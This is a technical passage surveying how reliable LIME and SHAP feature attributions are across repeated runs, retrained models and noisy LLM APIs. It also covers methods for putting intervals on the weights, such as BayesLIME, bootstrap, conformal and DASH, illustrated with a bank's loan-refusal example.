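Two proposed indices measure how well repeated LIME runs agree. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) takes the share of features that both runs in a pair selected and averages it over all pairs. If three runs return {debt, missed payments, job}, {debt, missed payments, age} and {debt, job, age}, every pair shares two of three features, so the VSI is 67%. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses the statistical distribution of the weights to check whether the runs agree on each feature's weight.

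*OptiLIME* (2020) uses both indices to search for the most stable explanation that still fits the model acceptably, as measured by R². This is convenient, but changing LIME's neighbourhood also changes the limit values, so the most stable explanation may be a precise estimate of different quantities from those originally of interest.

Neither index measures whether the order of the features is reliable. Several runs can select the same features, with statistically compatible weights, and still rank them differently. The CSI can even give imprecise explanations a high score, because weights with large standard errors are hard to tell apart. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) therefore tests the order directly with a measure called *k-stability*.

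They run the explanation method 50 times on the same input, which gives 50 weights for each feature, and smooth these into an estimated distribution. They then compare the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features by how much they overlap:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The upper integral is the area under both curves, and the lower one is the area under at least one of them. The distance is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. They then rank the features by average attribution, and $k$ is the length of the longest list, starting from the top, in which all pairs of features are at least 0.9 apart.

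For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 means their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the errors are independent, a single run would reverse such a pair about 3% of the time. The first two weights on the bank's printout differ by 0.07. With 100 perturbations and a standard error of 0.04, their distance is only 0.76, so the bank couldn't be confident even about which weight ranks first. With 5,000 perturbations, the gap is more than twelve standard errors, and the pair passes easily.

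Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, DiCE and a random baseline on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. LIME and SHAP used the same number of samples. Their results for random forests are as follows.

| Dataset | SHAP has the longer reliable list | Equal length | LIME has the longer reliable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% of inputs | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart Disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
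| Mobile | 84% | 12% | 4% |

SHAP also did better than LIME with the other three kinds of model tested. LIME's list was always at least as long as the random baseline's, but the two were the same length for 18% of the Churn inputs and 20% of the Heart Disease inputs. For those inputs, LIME's order would have been no more reproducible than a random one.

SHAP had a perfect record on Churn and Diabetes because it used so many samples that its attributions were practically identical in every run. A dataset with eight columns allows only 256 combinations of features, which a sampler can easily exhaust. Enough extra samples would eventually make attributions just as consistent on the other datasets, which is why Conti and colleagues keep each method's settings fixed. The table therefore compares the methods under one group of settings, and an analyst who can run more queries may find LIME's order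 reliable too.

The measure takes fairly little compute, since five runs gave much the same distances as 50, except on Mobile, where they exaggerated the separation. It can also show that a group of features is reliable when the order within it is not. On Churn, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four were separate for only about 30%. An analyst could then report the six as an unranked group.

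The distance can mislead in the unusual case where two features have the same average weight but one varies far more between runs. The curves then have different shapes, so the distance is above zero even though neither feature ranks ahead. By Conti and colleagues' formula, such a pair would pass the 0.9 threshold only if one feature's spread were more than eleven times the other's. A large $k$ also doesn't show that the order is correct.

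### Retraining with correlated features

The weights can also change when the bank retrains the model, and repeated runs on one model do not measure this change. Even with the same data, a different random seed can produce a model that relies on different columns. This happens most easily when columns are correlated. If the data contained the applicant's debt twice, once in dollars and once in euros, a model could use either column and predict equally well, and which one it used might depend on the seed. SHAP would then correctly assign importance to the dollar column for one model and the euro column for the next.

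In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can fully escape this problem. They consider rankings of features for a whole model, for example by average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own attribution for the first is larger. It is *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of Shapley values.

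Suppose retraining can produce one model in which income has a larger attribution than debt-to-income ratio, and another in which the order is reversed. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, it places income higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful.

The argument is valid but depends mainly on the assumption that two such models exist, which correlation alone does not guarantee. If income predicted repayment much better than debt-to-income ratio did, every retrained model might rank income first, even at a correlation of 0.9. Caraker and colleagues derive the two models from the stronger condition that swapping the two features leaves the expected loss unchanged. The features are then equally useful, and each ranks higher half of the time. Some real features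 seem to come close to this, since Caraker and colleagues report that the order flipped in 48% of cases on a breast cancer dataset.

"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. A ranking is faithful if it matches the order of one model's own attributions, even if those attributions don't describe the model's behaviour. The same proof would work for any score that two models can order differently.

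Caraker and colleagues also estimate how strongly a model favours one of two correlated features. Gradient boosting builds a model from a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Once a tree has split on one feature, it has used up the signal that the two share, and the other feature has only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its variance left to contribute, where $\rho$ is the correlation. From this they derive

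$$\frac{\text{attribution of the feature used first}}{\text{attribution of the other}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At $\rho=0.9$ the ratio is about 5.3. Over 100 rounds of boosting, their formulas give about 84 splits to the first feature and 16 to the other. They assume that attributions are proportional to the number of splits.

Caraker and colleagues measured much lower ratios than the formula's 5.3 at $\rho=0.9$. In models trained with XGBoost, a popular boosting package, the ratio of splits ranged from 1.3 for trees three levels deep to 2.5 for trees ten levels deep. At $\rho=0.3$ the formula gives 1.1, but the deepest trees already had a ratio of 2.2. They add a correction factor, which works reasonably well for trees with a single split but poorly for the deepest ones, and they advise readers to treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. I would therefore trust the direction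 of the effect but not the figure of 5.3.

They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument, and found two inconsistencies in their original axioms. The impossibility result rests only on the assumption about the two models, but the ratio depends on axioms about how often boosted trees split on each feature. Lean can confirm that the ratio follows from these axioms, but not that the axioms hold for real models, and the measured ratios suggest that they often don't.

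In a random forest, each tree learns independently, so a feature's advantage in one tree does not carry over to the next, and the ratio between the attributions should approach 1 as the number of trees grows. The attributions become more equal, but their order can still vary because a tiny difference is enough to put one feature first.

The more practical evidence comes from a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% of which showed unstable attributions. Caraker and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because the survey had little statistical power (32% at its 10% threshold). The figure does not give the chance that any particular pair of columns will swap, because it counts datasets, and a dataset with many columns has many pairs that could.

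Their remedy is to give up completeness. DASH trains several models with different seeds, averages each feature's absolute SHAP values within each model, and then averages the results across models. If two features are equally useful, each gets the larger value in about half the models, so their averages converge. Because the averages rarely match exactly, the analyst divides the average difference between the two features by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96.

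On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two related features flipped in 18.7% of cases with single models and in 3.7% with averages over 25 models. Bootstrapping the SHAP calculation, which repeats it on resampled data, left the rate at 18.8%. Bootstrapping only re-estimates one model's attributions, which may already have been precise. A bank would therefore not reduce this kind of instability by drawing more perturbations.

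The number of models needed grows quickly as the gap between two features shrinks. For two closely related tumour measurements in the breast cancer data, the average gap was only about 0.15 standard deviations, and the formula in the paper asks for about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%. With 25 models the pair still flipped 29.8% of the time. (With 50 it no longer flipped at all, so the formula may be too pessimistic here.)

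Averaging also changes what the explanation is about. The model that refused the applicant may have relied more on income than on debt-to-income ratio. DASH does not change the deployed model, but shows that models trained this way could have used either. When someone needs to understand one deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, next to the average. That would also suit the applicant, who has an interest in both what this model used and whether the reason would be the same under the bank's next model.

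### Noise in the explained model

A loan model on the bank's own computer normally gives the same answer to the same query, but language models that companies offer over the internet often do not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two reasons. The first is that the software deliberately picks each next token (a word or part of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. The second is a side effect of how companies run these models. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the numerical result. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, the log-probabilities it returned kept fluctuating.

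Setting the temperature to zero removes only the deliberate randomness, and users can't always do it. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't change the temperature of GPT-5. In that study, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three identical runs. Its overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but only 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs. A stable average can therefore hide changes in individual cases, and an explanation usually concerns an individual case.

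The noise in the probabilities also depends on how certain the model is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, on several types of processor, the noise is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a problem for surrogate methods because a model may be almost certain of its answer to the full prompt but much less certain once half of the sentences are missing. The probabilities for the perturbed prompts can therefore be noisier than those for the original, and an analyst who repeats only the original query could wrongly conclude that the noise is negligible.

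Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on attributions directly in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of whether open language models can explain closed ones. They used 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a short passage, and removed one sentence or other segment of the prompt at a time. A segment's attribution was the resulting change in the log-odds of the answer "true". They repeated the procedure five times for each of eleven models and correlated the results.

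| Model | Answers: correlation between runs | Attributions: correlation between runs | Attributions: rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the two GPT models, the attributions are less repeatable than the answers. This is expected, because an attribution is the difference between two noisy numbers, and subtracting them removes what they have in common but not the noise. The rank correlation is lower still, which Chlenski and colleagues explain by the many segments with attributions near zero, whose order changes from run to run. The most influential sentences are probably more stable than these rank correlations suggest.

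Two details affect how well these figures apply to surrogate weights. First, the interface returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so some log-odds were missing. In the worst pair of GPT-4.1 runs, only 73% of the segments had usable values in both runs. Values tended to be missing where the model was most confident. Second, each of these attributions comes from a single comparison, whereas a surrogate averages over many perturbations, which should reduce the effect of noise on each weight.

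Independent noise in the answers adds its variance to $\sigma^2$ in the standard-error formula. This adds little if the interface returns probabilities, but the Claude and GPT-5 families return none, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave them out. For such models, the analyst may be able to record only whether a given answer appeared, as a 1 or a 0. If the answer appears with probability $q$, the variance of that record is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at $q=0.5$. Combined with a misfit of 0.2, this raises $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.54. The standard error with 100 perturbations rises from 0.04 to 0.11, and getting back to 0.04 takes about seven times as many queries.

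Extra queries do not help if the company changes the model. Chlenski and colleagues also compared the repeat runs with a run from about two months earlier. The open models' attributions were identical to the earlier ones, but the correlation with the earlier run was 0.891 for GPT-4o, 0.925 for Gemini and 0.935 for GPT-4.1. Gemini had returned identical outputs in all five repeats, so repeating the explanation on the same day would have shown no variation.

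## Interval estimates for the weights

If the bank printed the weight for debt as 0.31 ± 0.08, the applicant would know that the weight was uncertain, but not why. An interval covers only the kinds of variation included in its calculation. For example, an interval calculated from twenty LIME runs on one model can't show how the weights would change if the bank retrained that model.

### Repeated runs and the bootstrap

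The simplest way to get an interval is to run the explanation many times with different random seeds. Suppose 20 runs of 100 perturbations give debt an average weight of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs. The weight from any single run then has an interval of roughly ±0.08. The average of all 20 is more precise. Its standard error is 0.04/√20, or 0.009, the same as for one run with 2,000 perturbations, and its 95% interval is ±0.019. The multiplier is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only 20 runs. With five runs it would be 2.78. An analyst who has done 20 runs should report their average rather than a single run.

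Even two runs are useful if the analyst has many inputs to explain. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares two runs per input. The median absolute change in the attribution for age, as a share of the total attribution, was 0.0009 for KernelSHAP and 0.0044 for LIME. If the errors are normally distributed and similar in size for all inputs, this median is 0.95 times the standard error of one run, so the two figures roughly equal the typical standard errors.

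The same study resamples whole inputs 2,000 times and reports an interval of 0.0041 to 0.0047 for LIME's median movement. This interval reflects the uncertainty in the median that comes from the choice of inputs, so it would be a mistake to print it as an error bar on a weight in one person's explanation.

The *bootstrap* needs only one run. From the 5,000 perturbations already queried, the analyst draws 5,000 with replacement and refits the surrogate, which takes little time. After 1,000 refits, the middle 95% of the weights for debt form an approximate 95% interval. Because each perturbation keeps its own output and closeness score, the bootstrap accounts for uneven scores and for independent noise in the explained model's outputs. If the software selects features, every refit must repeat the selection. Otherwise the interval leaves out the chance that a different draw would have dropped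 the feature.

The bootstrap can only reuse perturbations drawn in the run. In the two-feature bank model, a run that never included an applicant with missed payments but no debt gave debt a weight of 0 and missed payments a weight of 0.8. No resample can contain the missing combination, so every refit with a unique solution returns the same two weights. Both intervals therefore have zero width and miss the correct weight by 0.4. This is a real risk when there are almost as many features as perturbations.

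Resampling perturbations also misses uncertainty from anything the analyst chose once and kept fixed, including a random baseline. In the linear model where each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio adds 0.01 to the probability of refusal, debt contributes 0.15 for an applicant 15 points above the average. If the bank estimates that average from 100 random records whose ratios have a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. Debt's contribution is then 0.15 ± 0.03 (two standard errors), even if KernelSHAP computes the Shapley values exactly. To include the baseline error in the interval, the analyst has to draw a new set of baseline records for each run.

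### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

LIME's own regression can also supply the interval. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021 version) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which are Bayesian forms of LIME and KernelSHAP. A Bayesian method starts from a *prior* distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it with data to get a *posterior* distribution. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability.

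Their generative model describes how the outputs would arise if the surrogate were correct up to a random error:

$$f(z_i)=w^\top z'_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z_i)}\right)$$

$$w\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2)$$

In the first line, each output is the surrogate's prediction plus an error, which is allowed to be larger for perturbations far from the original input. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the misfit, not the kernel width. The second line gives the priors. Slack and colleagues set $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ to 0.000001 so that the prior on the misfit has almost no influence.

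For a deterministic model like the bank's, the error stands for the surrogate's misfit on whichever perturbations the run happens to draw.

With $X$ for the matrix of perturbations, $W$ for the diagonal matrix of their closeness scores and $y$ for the outputs, the posterior for the weights is

$$w\mid\sigma^2,X,y\sim\mathcal N(\hat w,\,V\sigma^2),\qquad V=(X^\top WX+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat w=VX^\top Wy$$

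The centre $\hat w$ is the usual weighted least-squares solution with a small ridge penalty, which the matrix $I$ contributes. BayesLIME therefore prints the same weights as LIME with the same scores and penalty, and adds an interval. The posterior for $\sigma^2$ is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution with $n_0+N$ degrees of freedom and scale $(n_0\sigma_0^2+Ns^2)/(n_0+N)$, where

$$s^2=\frac1N\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\big(f(z_i)-\hat w^\top z'_i\big)^2+\hat w^\top\hat w\right]$$

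With the tiny prior settings, the scale is practically $s^2$, which is the closeness-weighted average squared misfit plus a term that vanishes as $N$ grows. Without querying the model again, the software draws many values of $\sigma^2$, draws a set of weights for each value, and takes the range that holds 95% of the draws as the interval.

The error term has its own posterior, a Student's t distribution centred at zero with the same scale. The more closely it concentrates around zero, the better the surrogate fits. Slack and colleagues summarise it by its height at zero, which they call the probability density that the explanation perfectly captures the model's local behaviour. This score is hard to interpret because a density, unlike a probability, depends on the units of the output. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.2, the score is about 2, but it drops to about 0.02 if the bank expresses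 the same probabilities in per cent. The typical error of 0.2 is easier to interpret.

More perturbations shrink the width of the intervals for the weights towards zero, but Slack and colleagues prove that the bias of the linear surrogate remains in the error term. What they call the true feature importances are only the values to which the weights converge. In the two-feature bank model with equal closeness scores, the intervals for a typical run would be about as follows.

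| Perturbations | 95% interval for each weight | Typical misfit of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.400 ± 0.001 | 0.2 |

The last explanation misses the model's output by 0.2 on every perturbation, though a reader who saw only the middle column would think it was almost perfect.

If the explained model gives noisy answers, the noise also enters the error term. In the previous section's example of a language model that returns only whether an answer appeared, the error term would settle at 0.54, although the surrogate's misfit to the underlying probability is 0.2. The analyst can separate the noise from the misfit by sending some perturbations twice. Half the average squared difference between the paired answers estimates the noise variance, here 0.25. Subtracting this from 0.29, the square of the error term, leaves 0.04,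 the square of the misfit.

### How well calibrated the intervals are

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals in 13 settings: the COMPAS data on reoffending, the German Credit data with 1,000 loan applications, four classes of ImageNet photographs and seven handwritten digits. For each input they computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and checked whether the intervals contained the reference weights.

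| Setting | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's coverage is close to the nominal 95% almost everywhere. BayesSHAP does worse on the tabular data, where its intervals missed the reference more than twice as often as they should have. (The paper's text gives 89.2% as BayesSHAP's lowest coverage, but its table gives 87.9% for COMPAS.) On German Credit, the most relevant result for a bank, roughly one BayesSHAP interval in ten missed the reference.

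The reference weights came from the same methods with 10,000 perturbations. They are a sensible standard for sampling error, since they have only about a tenth of the error of the estimates under test. But if the values that the weights converge to with more perturbations misdescribe the model, the reference weights do too, so even perfect coverage would not show that the weights describe the model correctly.

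The percentages also apply to one weight at a time. Slack and colleagues divided each photograph into 20 patches, so in a calibrated explanation, an average of one of the 20 95% intervals will miss the true weight. If the misses were independent, all 20 intervals would contain their true weights only 36% of the time. An analyst who wants 95% confidence in the whole set can compute each interval at 99.75%, which makes it about one and a half times as wide.

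A narrow kernel can make BayesLIME's intervals too narrow. BayesLIME's error term uses the regression formula's assumption that outputs with low closeness scores are noisier. In the previous section's example, where only 500 of 5,000 perturbations counted, BayesLIME would report a standard error of about 0.006 instead of 0.018, and its 95% intervals would contain the limit value a little less than half of the time. Tests with LIME's default kernel for tables would hardly reveal this problem, because that kernel is wide and gives fairly even scores. Bootstrap intervals are safer when the kernel is narrow.

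### How many more perturbations are needed

LIME leaves the number of perturbations to the user. Slack and colleagues derive a formula for it from the posterior. The analyst draws $S$ perturbations to start with, computes $s^2$ and the average closeness score $\bar\pi$, and chooses a target $W$ for the interval. When features are on half the time, the posterior variance of a weight after $N$ perturbations is about $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$. (With every score equal to 1, this is the square of the standard error $2\sigma/\sqrt N$ from the previous section.) Setting $W$ equal to $q$ posterior standard deviations, where $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and subtracting what has already been drawn gives the number still needed:

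$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2}-S$$

Suppose 100 perturbations give $s^2=0.04$ and an average closeness of 0.5, and the analyst wants $W=0.05$. The fraction is 0.16 divided by 0.5 × (0.05/1.96)², or about 492, so the analyst needs roughly 390 more perturbations. Halving $W$ to 0.025 quadruples the total to about 1,970.

Slack and colleagues call $W$ the maximum width of the interval, but in their formula it is the distance from the centre to one end. The 492 perturbations therefore give a weight of, say, 0.31 ± 0.05, an interval 0.10 wide. An interval no wider than 0.05 from end to end requires about 1,970 perturbations.

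The number of perturbations required depends heavily on the input. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.05 for one applicant and 0.2 for another, the second explanation needs 16 times as many perturbations for the same precision. When Slack and colleagues applied the formula to images of the digit 4, starting from 200 perturbations, they found that the number needed varied significantly between images. A fixed default therefore gives some applicants much more precise weights than others. However, the formula relies on an estimate of $s^2$, and if a small first sample happens to fit well, that estimate will be too low and the formula will give too few perturbations.

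Slack and colleagues also propose *focused sampling*, which generates a pool of candidate perturbations, computes the variance of the surrogate's prediction for each, and favours those with high variance when choosing which to send to the model. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents a similar method, EAGLE, which picks the perturbations expected to provide the most information about the weights. On randomly chosen records from German Credit and a census income dataset, EAGLE's 90% credible intervals were narrower than those of BayesLIME and another Bayesian variant, BayLIME.

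Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the limit value at the stated rate. Focused sampling, in the steps Slack and colleagues give, refits the surrogate to the chosen perturbations without correcting for how it chose them. This selection changes the perturbation distribution, so the result, as with OptiLIME, may be a precise estimate of a different quantity.

### Tests, variance estimates and rankings

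Several methods address the same random draw but don't aim to give an interval for each weight. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) addresses the problem that LIME may select different features in different runs. It adds features to the surrogate one by one, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with what the surrogate doesn't yet account for. Before accepting the leading feature, it tests whether the lead over the runner-up could be due to chance, and draws more perturbations if it could. The number of queries needed is therefore unpredictable. Two features with exactly the same correlation would keep the test running until it reached a query limit.

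Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test importance scores that have already been computed. Their tests can confirm, with a high-probability guarantee, which features belong in the top $K$ and whether their order is right. An applicant who only wants to know the main reasons for a refusal may find this more useful than separate intervals for the weights.

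Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, estimate the variance of KernelSHAP's weights from the sampled combinations of features, so that the software can stop sampling once the errors are small compared with the differences between the weights. They also reduce the variance with *paired sampling*, which adds the complement of each drawn combination to the sample.

The bank's two-feature model with equal closeness scores shows how much paired sampling can help. One pair is the file with both problems and the file with neither, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. The other is the two files with a single problem, which both have an output of 0.1. Once a run has drawn each pair at least once, least squares gives both features a weight of exactly 0.4, however often each pair appears, because the interaction's effect cancels within the pairs. Ordinary random sampling of 100 perturbations leaves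 a standard error of 0.04. An analyst who uses paired sampling should also bootstrap whole pairs, because resampling single perturbations would break up the pairs and make the weights look less certain than they are.

*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (Schulz and colleagues, 2021) presents an ordinal-consensus method, which fits a diverse set of surrogates to bootstrap samples and measures how far they agree on the rank of each feature. This suits readers who care about order, but it discards the size of the weights. If debt ranks first in every surrogate, the consensus is equally strong whether its lead is small or large.

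*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill et al., 2024) introduces GPEC, a method that covers variation related to the shape of the model's decision boundary. When an applicant is close to a complicated stretch of that boundary, a slightly different file could get a very different explanation. GPEC fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to the explanations of many inputs. Its measure of similarity between inputs accounts for the shape of the boundary, so the uncertainty grows where the boundary is complicated. An applicant there would get a wide interval even if a thousand reruns of LIME all gave the same weights. GPEC can also add in an estimate of sampling error from a method such as BayesLIME.

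### Limited training data

All of these methods take the bank's model as given. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) instead consider the best model in the same class for the whole population, and call its explanation the optimal explanation. A model trained on 1,000 past loans only approximates the best one, so its explanation may differ. Marx and colleagues propose three ways to compute intervals that should contain the optimal explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

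The frequentist method collects every model that could still be the best. Learning theory gives a margin $\epsilon$ such that, with 95% probability, every model's average loss on the training data is within $\epsilon$ of its average loss in the population. The best model's training loss is then at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest in the class, because its training loss can be too high by $\epsilon$ and the lowest training loss can be too low by $\epsilon$. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest weight among all models within this $2\epsilon$ margin. Marx and colleagues search for these extremes by training models to push the weight up or down while keeping the loss low. If the search doesn't reach the true extremes, the interval is too narrow and the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

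The Bayesian method needs a prior over models and a way to sample from the posterior. Suppose the analyst samples 39 models and explains each one. The method treats the optimal explanation as one more draw from the same distribution, so its weight for a given feature is equally likely to fall into any of the 40 gaps below, between and above the 39 sampled weights. The range from the lowest to the highest sampled weight therefore contains the optimal weight with probability 38/40, or 95%.

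For neural networks, exact posterior sampling is usually too expensive. Marx and colleagues therefore offer a third method based on *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an interval from the errors a procedure made on cases with known answers. The true explanation of real data is never known, so they create such cases:

1. Draw a model from the prior and compute its explanation.
2. Use that model to generate new outcomes for the real inputs.
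3. Train a fresh model on these outcomes, explain it, and record how far its explanation is from the known one.

After 100 rounds, the 96th smallest distance becomes the half-width of a 95% interval around the explanation of the model trained on the real data. The guarantee is weaker than the Bayesian one because it holds on average over models drawn from the prior, not for the bank's particular data.

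Marx and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with three features, two of them correlated at 0.99. They drew 100 true linear models and generated 100 examples from each. They also included a naive method, which explains models fitted to 100 subsamples of the data and reports the spread.

| Method | Intervals containing the true explanation | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive refitting | 50.7% | 0.25 |
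| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The naive result matters most in practice because many analysts would try refitting on resampled data first. This method failed about half of the time. In an illustration where only one of two correlated features affected the outcome, the refitted models consistently underestimated that feature's importance. The likely cause is that ridge regression tends to split the effect between near-duplicate features, and does so on every subsample. The spread across the refitted models is therefore small even though the split is wrong.

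The Bayesian and conformal methods get their narrow intervals by relying on a prior, and Marx and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the chosen prior. When they drew the true models from a distribution with a different mean from the prior's, coverage fell to 75% for the Bayesian intervals but stayed above 98% for the conformal ones. With real data nobody can check the prior this way, and for a neural network with thousands of parameters it is hard to say what a reasonable prior would be.

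The conformal intervals separated the features more clearly on some real datasets than on others. For a dataset on car fuel economy, they showed with little uncertainty that engine displacement, horsepower and weight were all important. For a protein dataset, they gave almost no indication of which features mattered more, possibly because competing models relied on different ones.

An interval for the optimal explanation, like an average over retrained models, does not describe the model that turned the applicant down. It suits a researcher who studies why people default. If the bank printed it on the refusal letter, the stated reason could look doubtful, when the only doubt is whether the bank's model should have used that reason.

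Retraining large models takes a lot of computation, and some newer methods avoid it. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) places a bell-shaped distribution around the parameters of an already trained network, samples 100 versions of the network from it and explains each one. This takes 7,400 passes through the network per explanation, compared with 128 perturbations each for LIME and KernelSHAP in the same study. Because the distribution is centred on one trained network, it can't include a very different network that another random seed might have produced. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) derives ranges for the SHAP values of a single prediction, classifies features as robust or fragile, and compares the ranges with the variation between bootstrap-retrained models.

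*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) extends conformal intervals from the contributions of single features to those of whole modalities, such as all of a patient's images or all of the written notes. Its intervals vary with the input, whereas earlier conformal intervals for single features guaranteed only marginal coverage. Intervals with 95% marginal coverage contain the true value for 95% of inputs on average, but could miss it much more often for one kind of patient or applicant.

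### Regression tables for a whole model

Regression software normally prints a standard error and a p-value beside every coefficient. In *ϕ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) apply this format to SHAP explanations of a whole model. They compute SHAP values for a sample of real records, average the absolute values for each feature, and keep the $k$ features with the highest averages. They then regress the model's output on those features, with all variables standardised. The table lists each feature's SHAP importance next to its regression coefficient, standard error, 95% interval and p-value.

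The model stays fixed, so the intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of records but not from the limited training data. The coefficients would move by roughly the amount shown if the bank explained its model on another 1,000 applicants, but they could move much further if it retrained the model. The standard errors are HC3, a robust type that does not require the surrogate's misfit to be equally large everywhere.

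Each p-value tests whether a feature's coefficient is zero in the best linear fit to the model's output, given the features SHAP selected. A different $k$ would change the set of features, and with it the coefficients and the hypotheses being tested. Kim and colleagues call the p-values and intervals nominal because neither adjusts for the selection step. So a p-value below 0.001 for debt would not mean that the whole procedure, including selection, has a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. It also would not test the real relationship between debt and default, because the regression describes the model's output rather than actual defaults.

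A large p-value does not show that a feature is unimportant either. In the California house price example, average occupancy ranks second by SHAP importance, but its coefficient is −0.028, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.066 and a p-value of 0.56. The model uses the feature, but the feature's effect has no clear overall direction. The XOR filter with a keeping probability of 0.5 would produce the same pattern.

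To check the intervals, Kim and colleagues kept the features of seven real datasets, generated new outcomes from a known function and trained a random forest on them. They compared the coefficients from part of each dataset with those from the whole dataset. For six of the datasets, between 97% and 100% of the intervals contained the full-data coefficient, but for California housing only 75% did. The theory behind the intervals assumes that extreme values are not too common, and a few districts with extreme average occupancy may have violated this assumption. The rates probably overstate the intervals' coverage slightly, because the full dataset includes the records used to compute each interval.

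The table also reports how well the linear surrogate fits and how much its coefficients change when the analyst bootstraps the records. For the California data with the original house prices, the surrogate had an average R² of 0.78, but its coefficients changed by 65% of their overall size in a typical resample. For a dataset of aircraft-wing noise, the R² was lower, at 0.63, but the coefficients changed by only 8%. Neither measure can replace the other, which is also why BayesLIME keeps its error term separate from the intervals for the weights.

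*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for a feature's mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values across the whole population. These intervals concern the true average outcome for people with given features, not the output of one trained model, so they are closer in purpose to the intervals of Marx and colleagues than to the ϕ-Table.

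### Combining sources of variation

Independent errors combine by adding their variances. If the draw of perturbations gives debt's weight a standard error of 0.04 and retraining gives it a standard deviation of 0.10, the total is √(0.04² + 0.10²), or 0.108. Removing the sampling error would only reduce this to 0.10. An analyst who wants one interval for both can train several models, explain each with a fresh set of perturbations and use the spread of the results, provided they note on the printout that the interval also covers retraining. As the naive method's failure shows, even that spread omits any error that all the models share.

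| Method | Variation covered | Variation missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Draw of perturbations; noise in the model's answers | Retraining; settings that stay fixed | New queries for every run |
| Bootstrap of the perturbations | Draw of perturbations; independent noise | Combinations never drawn; retraining; fixed settings | Refits only |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP (Slack and colleagues) | Draw of perturbations, with the surrogate's misfit reported separately | Retraining; part of the sampling error when closeness scores are very uneven | Almost nothing beyond the original run |
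| S-LIME | Effect of the draw on which features are selected | Retraining; fixed settings | Extra queries until the leading feature is clear |
| Covert and Lee's variance estimates | Draw of feature combinations in KernelSHAP | Retraining; choice of baseline | Little beyond KernelSHAP |
| Ordinal consensus | Effect of resampling on the ranks | Size of the weights; retraining | Many refits |
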